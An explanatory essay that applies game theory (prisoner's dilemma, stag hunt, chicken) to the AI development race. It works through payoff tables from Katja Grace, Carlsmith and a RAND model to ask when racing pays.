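# Is AI development a prisoner's dilemma? When racing pays and when it does not

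## The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and how to tell them apart

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Some of the people leading it now say that development may soon have to slow down, but no company is willing to slow down alone. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In July 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”*, relayed a story from the American outlet Axios that called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. According to the story, AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks losing commercially, strategically and technically.

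Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma affects what an agreement to slow down requires. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so a promise to slow down is not credible unless something enforces it. Other games sound similar in a one-sentence summary but have a stable outcome in which both sides go slow. Katzke and Futerman (2024), for instance, argue that the international race to artificial superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", not a prisoner's dilemma.

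### Four outcomes in a table

Take two developers, A and B, which may be companies or states. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between two moves: race or go slow. Going slow can stand for a full pause, a limit on capabilities or simply more time spent on safety, depending on who is building the model. Game theorists call the value that a player puts on an outcome its payoff, and they have a letter for each of the four payoffs that a player can receive:

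- R, the "reward", when both go slow;
- T, the "temptation", for racing while the other side goes slow;
- P, the "punishment", when both race;
- S, the "sucker's payoff", for going slow while the other side races.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

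If B goes slow, A gets 6 by going slow too and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by going slow and 4 by racing. Racing is A's dominant strategy because it is better for A whatever B does, and going slow is dominated. The same holds for B. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, A needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion, not B's payoffs or even whether B is rational.

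A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing only their own move. In the table, both players racing is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to going slow would drop from 4 to 2. If both go slow, either player could get 8 instead of 6 by switching to racing, so that pair of moves isn't an equilibrium. Two sensible players therefore end up with 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both went slow.

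### Two questions that identify the game

Which game a player is in depends on its payoffs. We first check whether the player gains by racing when its rival goes slow (T > R) and whether it gains by racing when its rival races (P > S). If it gains in both cases, we also need to compare R and P. The table below starts from the example above and changes one or two payoffs at a time.

| Game | R | T | P | S | Gain by racing if the rival goes slow? | Gain by racing if the rival races? | Nash equilibria |
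|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | No | Yes | Both go slow; both race |
| Chicken | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No | One races, the other goes slow |
| Harmony game | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | No | No | Both go slow |
| Deadlock | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Both race |

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which racing is dominant for both sides, though both would rather both go slow than both race. The stag hunt differs by a single payoff. Its name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave for rabbits does better to leave too. Similarly, each side in a stag hunt over AI wants to go slow if the other goes slow and to race if the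 other races. The game is also called an assurance game, trust dilemma or coordination game.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an essay on why states that want peace still arm against one another, Jervis (1978) distinguishes the two games by the players' motives. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to defect, while stag hunters have only defensive ones. A stag hunter may still defect out of worry that a companion has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist a passing rabbit, or doubts some third member of the party. Jervis observes that voicing such a suspicion makes the others more likely to defect.

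So a stag hunter, unlike a prisoner, has to judge what the other side will do. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to race or go slow. With the stag hunt payoffs above, racing is worth an average of 4.5 (from 5 and 4) and going slow an average of 4 (from 6 and 2). Game theorists then call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium, because racing is the better move at even odds. Both sides would still prefer the equilibrium in which both go slow, but to get there each needs some reason to be confident that the other will go slow too. How much confidence they need depends on the payoffs.

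Chicken gets its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so P is the lowest payoff. Each player wants to race if its rival will give way, and to give way if its rival will not. This rewards stubbornness, and Jervis notes that a player tries to convince its opponent that it will stand firm whatever happens. Such behaviour makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

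In a harmony game, going slow is the dominant strategy, so no treaty is necessary. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of convinced free traders, who think open borders are best for their own country even when other countries close theirs. (Oye's formal condition is slightly different, that a player would rather cooperate alone than defect alone, but the free traders meet the definition used here.) In deadlock, the opposite extreme, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual slowdown. In Oye's example, the United States and the Soviet Union would have been in deadlock if both had preferred an arms race to arms control. Negotiation cannot help two sides in deadlock, because there is no joint gain to negotiate over.

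Two developers racing flat out could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a stag hunt in which trust has failed. An observer cannot tell which from their behaviour alone, because it is the same in all three. The games differ in the developers' payoffs, which determine what agreements to slow down they would accept.

Both sides can also end up racing when only one of them has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A has those payoffs and B has those of the stag hunt. B would go slow if A did, but A races whatever B does. If B knows this, B races too, since racing then gets it 4 instead of 2, and both finish with 4 when they could have had 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of game a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma.

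Which payoffs the danger from AI lowers matters as much as how large the danger is. Suppose the players in the original prisoner's dilemma also risk a catastrophe, such as an AI escaping human control, that lowers each player's expected payoff by 3. If the risk arises only when both players race and cut corners, only P falls, from 4 to 1, and the game becomes chicken. If one reckless player is enough to endanger both, T, P and S fall to 5, 1 and −1, while R stays at 6. The game is then a stag hunt. Neither player gains by racing if the other holds back, but a player whose rival is racing still does better by racing too, because the danger is already there. Racing becomes the worse response to a racing rival only if the second racer adds enough danger to push P below S. Different assumptions about when the danger arises explain much of the disagreement among formal models of the AI race.

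### How a laboratory game became the picture of arms races

The prisoner's dilemma was played before it had its name. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried it out on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that had taken up game theory because of its possible use in nuclear strategy, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that the colleagues played a hundred rounds for pennies, with slightly unequal stakes. Equilibrium play in every round would have earned one of them nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium for both but less than full cooperation would have paid.

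Flood and Dresher saw this as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to play Nash equilibria. John Nash, who had worked out the concept, replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which each can respond to the other's moves. If such a game has no fixed end, it is an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. Nash expected quite different results if the players changed partners and learned nothing of earlier choices until the end. The gloomy conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma therefore applies to a game played once, and whether the AI race is such a game is debatable.

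A few months later, the mathematician Albert Tucker made up a story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If both keep silent, both get a light sentence on a minor charge. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long term. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Rasmusen (2005), who wrote to Tucker to ask where the story came from, lists Tucker's handout of May 1950 as "A Two-Person Dilemma". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first appearance in print of the name "prisoner's dilemma" to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though Tucker often gets the credit for it.

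From there the game spread into many fields, and Roth mentions arms races first among the problems for which it became a metaphor. It appeals as a model of arms races because a state may prefer to be armed whether or not its rival arms, even though both would be safer and richer without the weapons. The stag hunt is another possible model, and Jervis opened the 1978 essay with it and printed the two games side by side. In Jervis's version, the states' first choice is that all disarm. Their second is to be armed while others are not, their third is an arms competition with a high risk of war, and their last is to be disarmed among armed neighbours. States with these preferences arm because they fear being disarmed among armed neighbours, not because they want an advantage over a peaceful rival.

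Jervis also found a British army memorandum of 1903 that works through most of such a table. It concerns a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain builds, it gains a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia builds, Russia gains an offensive one. If both build, the advantages cancel out and Britain has spent a good deal of money, but it is much better off than if Russia had built alone. The memorandum concludes in favour of building. As Jervis remarks, it leaves out the case in which neither side builds, so it gives T, S and P but not R. Without R, we can't tell whether Britain would have wanted to build even if Russia did not, which is what distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

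*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (Wagner 1983) contends that these two games seldom do justice to the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. Oye adopted Wagner's advice to check a conflict for deadlock before asking why two sides with a common interest failed to secure it.

Much like the railway memorandum, the Axios story leaves out whether a company would still gain by racing if it knew that every rival was going slow. The claim that all would be safer if all slowed down puts R above P, and the claim that whoever slows alone risks losing suggests that P is above S. Both claims fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. Defenders of racing do often give a reason to race even if rivals slow down. *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, a forum post, quotes and rejects one such argument, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button". *A Prisoner’s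 Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report on AI able to replace people at most economic and military tasks, lists influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage as possible gains for the winner.

If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, the gains from being first outweigh the added danger, so a developer does better by racing even when its rivals are certain to go slow. If its rivals race, it must race too or lose to them. Every developer would still rather have everyone go slow than have everyone race, but none can bring that about alone.

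## Katja Grace's argument that a selfish developer may lose by going fast

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, has argued since 2022 that racing may be a bad choice even for a developer that cares only about itself and isn't bound by a treaty. Such a developer would also suffer if its own AI caused a catastrophe, so it has to weigh the benefit of being first against the added danger of going fast.

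In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses "slowing down" to mean any of a general drop in the speed of AI progress, a shift of people and money from riskier research to other work, or a halt to certain systems until there is strong confidence in their safety. In the small games that follow, going slow means not building.

### From arms race to suicide race

Grace begins with an ordinary arms race, which she treats as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player who builds weapons gives up one unit, and whoever ends the round with more weapons takes everything the other player has, which is ten units. In what she calls the suicide race, a player who builds still gives up one unit, but if either player builds, both lose their ten units and neither wins anything.

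The "safety-or-suicide race" mixes these two games. If anyone builds, there is some chance of total destruction, and otherwise the players get what they would have got in the arms race. With that chance at 50%, a player who builds alone pays one unit and then has even odds of losing ten or gaining ten, which averages out at −1. In the notation of the previous section, one player's payoffs are:

| Game | R (both go slow) | T (race alone) | P (both race) | S (go slow alone) | Type of game |
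|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safety-or-suicide race, 50% | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 | Harmony game |

Under the same rules, if the chance of destruction is p, racing alone is worth 9 − 20p and mutual racing is worth −1 − 10p. Going slow is still worth 0 if the rival goes slow and −10 if the rival races. Racing is the better choice against a slow rival only if p is below 45%, and against a racing rival only if p is below 90%. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45%, a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and a harmony game above 90%.

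Grace made up these numbers and points out that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. If each player loses 90 units in a catastrophe instead of ten, the lower cut-off falls from 45% to 9%, but the upper one stays at 90%. As in the earlier example of one reckless player endangering both, joining a race already under way adds no danger. Even in the suicide race, a player who stays out saves only the one unit that building costs. These games therefore give a strong reason not to start a race but only a weak reason not to join one.

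Going slow also requires a good deal of trust. In the 50% game, a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to race or go slow expects −3.5 from racing and −5 from going slow, so mutual racing is risk-dominant. Going slow is better only if the player is at least 80% sure the rival will too.

### What changes when the AI can win

In her 2023 Time article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Grace argues that some party can in theory get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". The fear is that superhuman systems will have goals that conflict with humanity's and be able to pursue them without help. A developer that speeds up may then improve its chance of finishing first while lowering the chance that finishing first benefits any human. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea the same year, she adds that a developer's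 good intentions hardly matter if nobody can control the system.

Whether speed harms the racer depends on several factors that Grace lists in the Time article. One is how much safety a developer gains by going slower. If an extra year of work barely reduces the danger, two developers who both hold back are nearly as likely to die as two who race, and R is hardly better than P. Another is how much the danger rises when an additional party speeds up, which is assumed to be zero in the small games. A third is whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster. A company that expects to lose some customers has much less reason to race than a state that expects to be conquered if it loses.

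The last two items on the list concern how a slow developer can affect its rivals. Its safety research may make their AI less dangerous, which raises S, the payoff for being left behind. The rivals may also respond to its restraint, a possibility that a table of simultaneous moves leaves out. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Grace makes what she calls "a wild proposal", that the United States slow down a lot without waiting for China. Chinese leaders would see a rival giving up a lead and might conclude that the Americans really believe in the danger.

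Grace built a spreadsheet to see how such quantities combine. In it, two players each divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and one of them is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Effort on capabilities raises a player's chance of being first. Each player's total safety is its own safety effort plus a fraction of the other's.

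In the spreadsheet for one of Grace's examples, a player does best to put everything into safety, even though the conditions seem to favor racing. AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is less trustworthy than the player, with a 5% chance of spoiling the future even if its AI is safe. The player has a 50% chance of being first if it matches the rival's effort, and no chance if it puts everything into safety. Half of any safety effort carries over to the rival.

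Rough arithmetic shows why, if doom and lock-in count as bad outcomes and everything else counts as good. If both race, the chance of a bad outcome is 14% whoever wins. If the player works only on safety, the rival gets half the protection, and the chance falls to about 7%. But the player gives up a 50% chance of being first, and a rival who finishes first has a 5% chance of spoiling an otherwise good future. The chance of a good future is therefore about 88% with full safety effort and 84% with full racing. Racing would be the better choice if less than about a sixth of the safety work reached the rival, or if the rival would spoil more than about one good future in seven. Grace says the models "probably aren't very good" and claims only that the answer is far from obvious.

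The spreadsheet also assumes that the player weighs outcomes for the whole world. Grace concedes in the Time article that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a lot. For them, the prize is larger relative to the harm of a catastrophe, and the game may be a prisoner's dilemma even though the public would lose if either company rushed.

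### Racing and having a reason to race

Many people find it hard to accept that going fast may be against a developer's own interests, because developers say they are racing and act as if they were. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds by comparing them to chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are playing chess, but any of them who wants a prize is making a mistake. Likewise, many people can build AI very fast even if speed isn't the best selfish move.

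Grace argues that the distinction matters because developers use the race to justify imposing serious harm on other people and giving up on coordination, on the grounds that rivals will never stop. Both justifications require real incentives to race, and the fact that others are racing isn't enough. The title refers to the wooden horse that the Trojans of Greek legend pulled into their city with enemy soldiers hidden inside. In Grace's analogy, several cities are dragging horses through their gates, each anxious to get its horse in before its enemies do, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing its neighbours do this doesn't give a city a good reason to want the biggest horse.

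The post adds no new payoffs to the 2022 games, but it shifts the burden of proof onto the racers, who have to show that the treasure is likely enough. If they are wrong about that, better information could stop the race, which in a prisoner's dilemma would take an enforced treaty. Grace points out in the 2022 essay that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, and that this only requires people to understand that eating sand is bad for them. She acknowledges that irrational people and people with unusual values would remain a problem.

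### Should the careful developer stay ahead?

Many people conclude that if someone is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it should be the most careful developer. On this view, calls to slow down mostly hold back those who listen to them. As Grace reconstructs the argument from conversations with friends, if there is even a small chance of survival and a rival will build regardless, the whole future may depend on who gets there first.

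To test this argument, we need to know the chance of catastrophe under each winner and how much racing changes each side's chance of winning. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives illustrative figures in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay that draws on Grace's. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does. Racing reduces that chance by the full ten percentage points only if it turns certain defeat into certain victory.

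Suppose a careful developer, A, has a 30% chance of beating its racing rival, B, if it goes slow and a 60% chance if it races. Racing makes A 30 points more likely to win, and a win by A carries ten points less risk than a win by B, so the total risk of catastrophe falls by three points, from 57% to 54%. But A's racing may also add danger. If a closer race makes both sides skimp on safety, and this raises the risk by five points whoever wins, the total comes to 59%, and extinction is more likely than if A had gone slow.

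| B is racing | A goes slow | A races, no added danger | A races, five points of added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is first | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Catastrophe | 57% | 54% | 59% |
| Survival, A in charge | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| Survival, B in charge | 28% | 16% | 14% |

A may also care about who is in charge afterwards. If A thinks a world led by B is as good as one led by itself, then given the added danger it should go slow, since the total chance of survival is 43% if it goes slow and 41% if it races. But if A thinks B's world is only half as good, it should race despite the danger. The break-even point is about 86%. So two people who agree on every probability in the table can still disagree about racing if they disagree about how good B's world would be.

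Grace suspects that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal have a similar chance of creating a good world. Her friends disagree because the other side may be more foolish and may lock in a badly thought-out version of its current values. She doesn't claim to have settled this in the conversation, and turns to the spreadsheet instead.

If B is willing to go slow, the case for racing is much weaker. Carlsmith puts the risk of extinction at 10% when neither side rushes, and A would raise it to 50% by rushing alone. Even if A were then certain to be first, it would gain only if it thought a shared world less than 56% as good as one it led itself. If the shared world's value is midway between that of a world led by A and one led by B, B's world must be worth less than a ninth of A's, not far above extinction. With less extreme values, the game is a stag hunt. Carlsmith also describes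 it that way, but stresses that this doesn't show the incentives favour slowing down overall, because real players may have false beliefs about the danger.

A subtler argument for a careful leader is that a company well ahead of the rest would have time to stop near the end and make its system safe, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". In the interview with Hear This Idea, Grace doubts that a company on the verge of AI that could take over the world would pick the right moment to pause, or pause for long. She thinks even a six-month pause agreed in advance might well last longer, though she admits she may be naive about this. I find her doubt reasonable, but it is a guess about how companies behave under pressure.

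Each side may also believe that it is the more careful one. In the Time article, Grace imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. If Bob thinks the same way, they both sprint.

### Computing power stored up during a pause

Even a slowdown that everyone joins might backfire. Suppose developers stop training more capable models for five years while chip makers keep improving their chips. When the pause ends, developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and AI might leap ahead instead of improving step by step. Safety researchers and the rest of society would have less time with each level of capability. This stored-up potential is usually called "hardware overhang". In the race games, it lowers R, the payoff for mutual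 restraint that the stag hunt depends on.

Grace lists this among the reasons fast progress now might be safer, and writes that such considerations "could basically all go either way". She concedes more in the interview with Hear This Idea, where she agrees that slowing the visible consequences of AI, but not the underlying progress, could be worse than doing nothing. Her 2022 list of ways to slow down includes cutting the supply of computing power, which would directly limit the overhang, but she doesn't present it as a reply to the objection.

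Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, gave a fuller reply in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). The organisation searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event halted a technology and rapid catch-up followed, but found no good example of the full pattern. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 with the Second World War while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. The record rose very fast from 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it, but didn't quite get back to the old trend.

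According to the article, governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a field that regulators have stopped, and chip makers have less reason to improve their products if one of their main customers stops buying. The last reason is weaker for a pause that stops only training new models, since companies would still need chips to run the ones they already sell. AI Impacts concludes that overhang is plausible and worth considering, but shouldn't be the default expectation.

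## The RAND model: a first-mover prize against a shared cost

Grace's small games use made-up numbers for the stakes. In their RAND report, Abraham and colleagues use variables instead, so they can work out exactly when a race between two countries, such as the United States and China, is a prisoner's dilemma. This depends on the value of being first to AGI, the value of being second, how much racing raises a country's chance of being first, and how much racing harms both countries.

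In this model, going slow means following a "baseline" strategy for developing AGI, and racing means following an "accelerated" one, which is faster because it gives less priority to reducing risk. A country that goes slow is still building AGI and may get there before a rival that races.

### The payoffs

Each country chooses once whether to race or go slow, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one then develops AGI. That country receives A. The other receives B, which is normally smaller but still positive, because a country can adopt AGI that its rival has built. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If one races and the other goes slow, the slow country is first with probability x, which lies between 0 and 50%, and the racer with probability 1 − x.

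If either country races, both also lose c, the shared cost, which is the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues have in mind weapons made with the help of AI, an AGI that escapes control, and instability between great powers that leads to war. None of these is certain, so c is easiest to think of as an average loss. If racing brings a 10% chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 50 units, c is 5.

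The table below gives one country's expected payoffs. The last two columns use the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%.

| Outcome | Chance of being first | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (both go slow) | 50% | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| T (race alone) | 1 − x | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 3 |
| P (both race) | 50% | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 1 |
| S (go slow alone) | x | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | −1 |

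Suppose the rival is going slow. By racing, a country raises its chance of being first from 50% to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. It also loses c, because there would have been no shared cost if it had gone slow too. Racing is therefore better against a slow rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In the example, racing raises the chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and first place is worth 8 more than second, so the expected gain is 2.

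Now suppose the rival is racing. A country that goes slow is first with probability x, and racing brings its chance back up to 50%. The increase is again 0.5 − x, so the gain is again 2. The rival has already imposed the shared cost c on both countries, so racing adds no further cost and is always better.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from racing is larger than c, as in the column for c = 1, and a stag hunt if the gain is smaller, as in the column for c = 5. When c = 5, a country should go slow if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. Deadlock can't occur in this model because both countries always prefer a mutual slowdown to a mutual race, by c.

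### How large is the prize?

Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B, x or c, but the formula still puts an upper limit on c in a prisoner's dilemma. Since x can't be negative, racing can't raise a country's chance of being first by more than 50 percentage points. If c is more than half of A − B, the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, however much speed a country gains by racing. In the example, that limit is 4.

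The size of A − B depends largely on whether a lead lasts. If the runner-up soon catches up, B might be 8 instead of 2. The gain from racing then falls from 2 to 0.5, and a shared cost of 1 is enough to make the game a stag hunt. If the winner can permanently shut out its rival, A − B might be 40. The gain is then 10, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma even with a shared cost of 5.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, simulates competition between two economies under a wide range of assumptions. In some runs technology spreads to the follower and the gap closes, while in others a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. Even without AI that rapidly improves itself, a leader can pull away because wider use of its systems generates data for improving them, or because its profits pay for more hardware. The simulations leave out misuse and loss of control, so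 they are relevant to the size of the prize but not to c.

Being second might even be better than being first, if the follower can benefit from the leader's efforts. Abraham and colleagues call this possibility plausible and significant. If B is larger than A, racing mostly helps a country reach the worse position, and going slow is the dominant strategy even if the shared cost is tiny.

### Only the added danger counts

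The table has no cost for the outcome in which both countries go slow, but slow development need not be safe for the argument to hold. Abraham and colleagues describe AGI built slowly as having lower risks than AGI built in a race. Any danger present in all four outcomes lowers all four payoffs equally and doesn't affect the choice, so c should include only the danger that racing adds.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is still about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats both figures as scenario inputs, not estimates.

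Suppose each country in the example above would lose 4 units in a catastrophe. The expected loss is 40% of 4, or 1.6, under slow development and 75% of 4, or 3, under racing. Racing therefore adds 1.4, which is less than the gain of 2 from racing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who treats slow development as safe would set c at 3 instead of 1.4 and mistake the game for a stag hunt. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about slow development, but thinks racing is as dangerous as before, therefore has more reason to race.

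### When the rival is already racing

Once the rival races, the size of the shared cost, c, doesn't affect the choice. In the example, racing back is worth 6 − c and going slow is worth 4 − c, so racing is better by 2 whatever c is. No shared cost can therefore make racing dominated in this model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that the stag hunt describes a choice made before the race begins, and that the danger no longer deters anyone once the race is under way.

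A similar argument applies to companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

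In Grace's games, a high enough risk of destruction made racing a dominated strategy, because building itself had a cost and a catastrophe left nothing to win. In the RAND model, racing has no private cost, and the countries receive A and B in full before c is subtracted. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that linking the danger to the rewards could change the strategies.

Their appendix describes a game in which going slow is dominant, but it requires x to be above 50%, so that the slow country is more likely to be first. They think this is unlikely, though they mention that accidents during a race might cause a public backlash and stall progress, which would make racing less useful.

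### If a second racer adds danger

All this assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list the case where two are more dangerous as a possible extension of their model, but don't work it out. The arithmetic below is a further illustration and isn't taken from their report.

Suppose the shared cost is 5 if one country races and 8 if both do. Mutual racing is then worth 6 − 8 = −2, while going slow against a racing rival is still worth −1. By racing too, a country gains 2 from its better chance of being first but loses 3 from the danger it adds. Against a slow rival, racing is worth 3 and going slow is worth 6. Going slow is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so it is dominant and the game is a harmony game.

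Racing brings a country the same gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B), whether its rival races or goes slow. The country does better by racing if this gain exceeds the danger its own racing adds. That added danger is the full danger of having one racer if the rival is going slow, but only the increase from one racer to two if the rival is racing. The table shows the results with the same A, B and x as before.

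| Shared cost if one races | Shared cost if both race | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Chicken |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | −2 | −1 | Harmony game |
| 100 | 101 | 6 | −92 | −95 | −96 | Stag hunt |

The danger is by far the greatest in the bottom row, but a country still does better by racing if its rival races, because its own racing adds only 1 to a cost of 100. So evidence that a race would be very dangerous isn't enough to show that a country should stay out. We also need to know how much of the danger would remain if it did.

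The model's setup gives one reason to expect a second racer to add danger. Abraham and colleagues apply the shared cost even when the slow country reaches AGI first. That makes sense for dangers that come from the race itself, such as war between great powers. But if the danger comes only from AGI built by a racing country, a slow country has a chance x of averting it by getting there first, and it gives up that chance if it races.

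With x = 25% and a shared cost of 10, the expected cost is 7.5 if one country races and 10 if both do. The second racer adds 2.5 to the expected cost, which is more than the gain of 2 from racing, so going slow is dominant. In this version, the same is true for any shared cost above 8. The result that no cost is large enough to deter racing therefore depends on assuming that a careful country can't reduce the danger by winning.

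People who favour racing often argue that once a rival races, most of the danger already exists and joining in adds little. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that no rival is certain to race, and that going slow makes a rival less likely to race. They decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to.

Their payoff tables show how much the objection matters. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0. They lower P to 1 because of the dangers of a mutual race, and then lower T to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Racing alone is now worth no more than going slow together, so they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But P is still above S, so racing is never worse than going slow, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. To make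 going slow the better reply to a racer, they would have to put P below 0. They mention that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would lower P relative to S, but they leave this out of their tables.

I don't know of any good estimate of how much danger a second racer adds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more competitors mean a greater risk of doom, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. That doesn't make racing a dominated strategy, because the danger each firm adds would also have to outweigh what the firm gains by racing.

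Gan builds this extension into a model of two countries that might agree to pause. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over the future is worth another 4. A country gets none of that control if only its rival races, and half if both do.

After development costs, T, R, P and S are 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma even though joining a race doubles the risk. If the risk with two racers rose above about 53% and the other numbers stayed the same, a country would do better to wait when its rival races. It would still gain by racing when its rival waits, so the game would become chicken.

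### Playing round after round

Governments can change their minds about AI policy, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game in which the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI doesn't arrive with probability p. If it doesn't, the countries receive an interim return from their progress so far and the game continues. If it does, they receive the payoffs described above and the game ends. When p is 80%, they receive interim returns for an average of four rounds.

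First suppose that each country picks one move and sticks to it. Let C be the interim return to each country if both go slow, and F the return to a country that races alone. Both going slow is then an equilibrium if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < (p / (1 − p)) × (C − F).

The left side is what a country that races alone gains or loses when AGI arrives. The right side is what it gives up in the meantime. Suppose c is 5, so that a country racing alone loses 3 when AGI arrives. If a lone racer earns 2 per round and each country earns 1 when both go slow, racing alone earns an extra 4 over the four rounds. This outweighs the loss of 3, so racing is the better choice, although a single round with c = 5 would be a stag hunt. If going slow earns more in the meantime, restraint can be stable even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

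Abraham and colleagues write that cooperation is easier to sustain when p is high, because the interim returns matter more. But by their formula, a higher p helps only if C is larger than F. If a country can earn more by racing alone, for example because better models sell well long before AGI arrives, a longer wait makes restraint harder.

The countries can also punish cheating with the grim trigger, the strategy from Nash's reply to Flood and Dresher, in which both countries race for good once either one races. To isolate the effect of the threat, suppose that interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that breaks the agreement races alone for one round. If AGI arrives in that round, the country benefits from its full advantage. If not, its rival starts racing too, and their chances are equal again.

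This threat reduces the expected gain from cheating from 2 to 2 × (1 − p). At p = 80%, the gain is 0.4, so a shared cost of 1 deters cheating. In a single round, the same cost produces a prisoner's dilemma.

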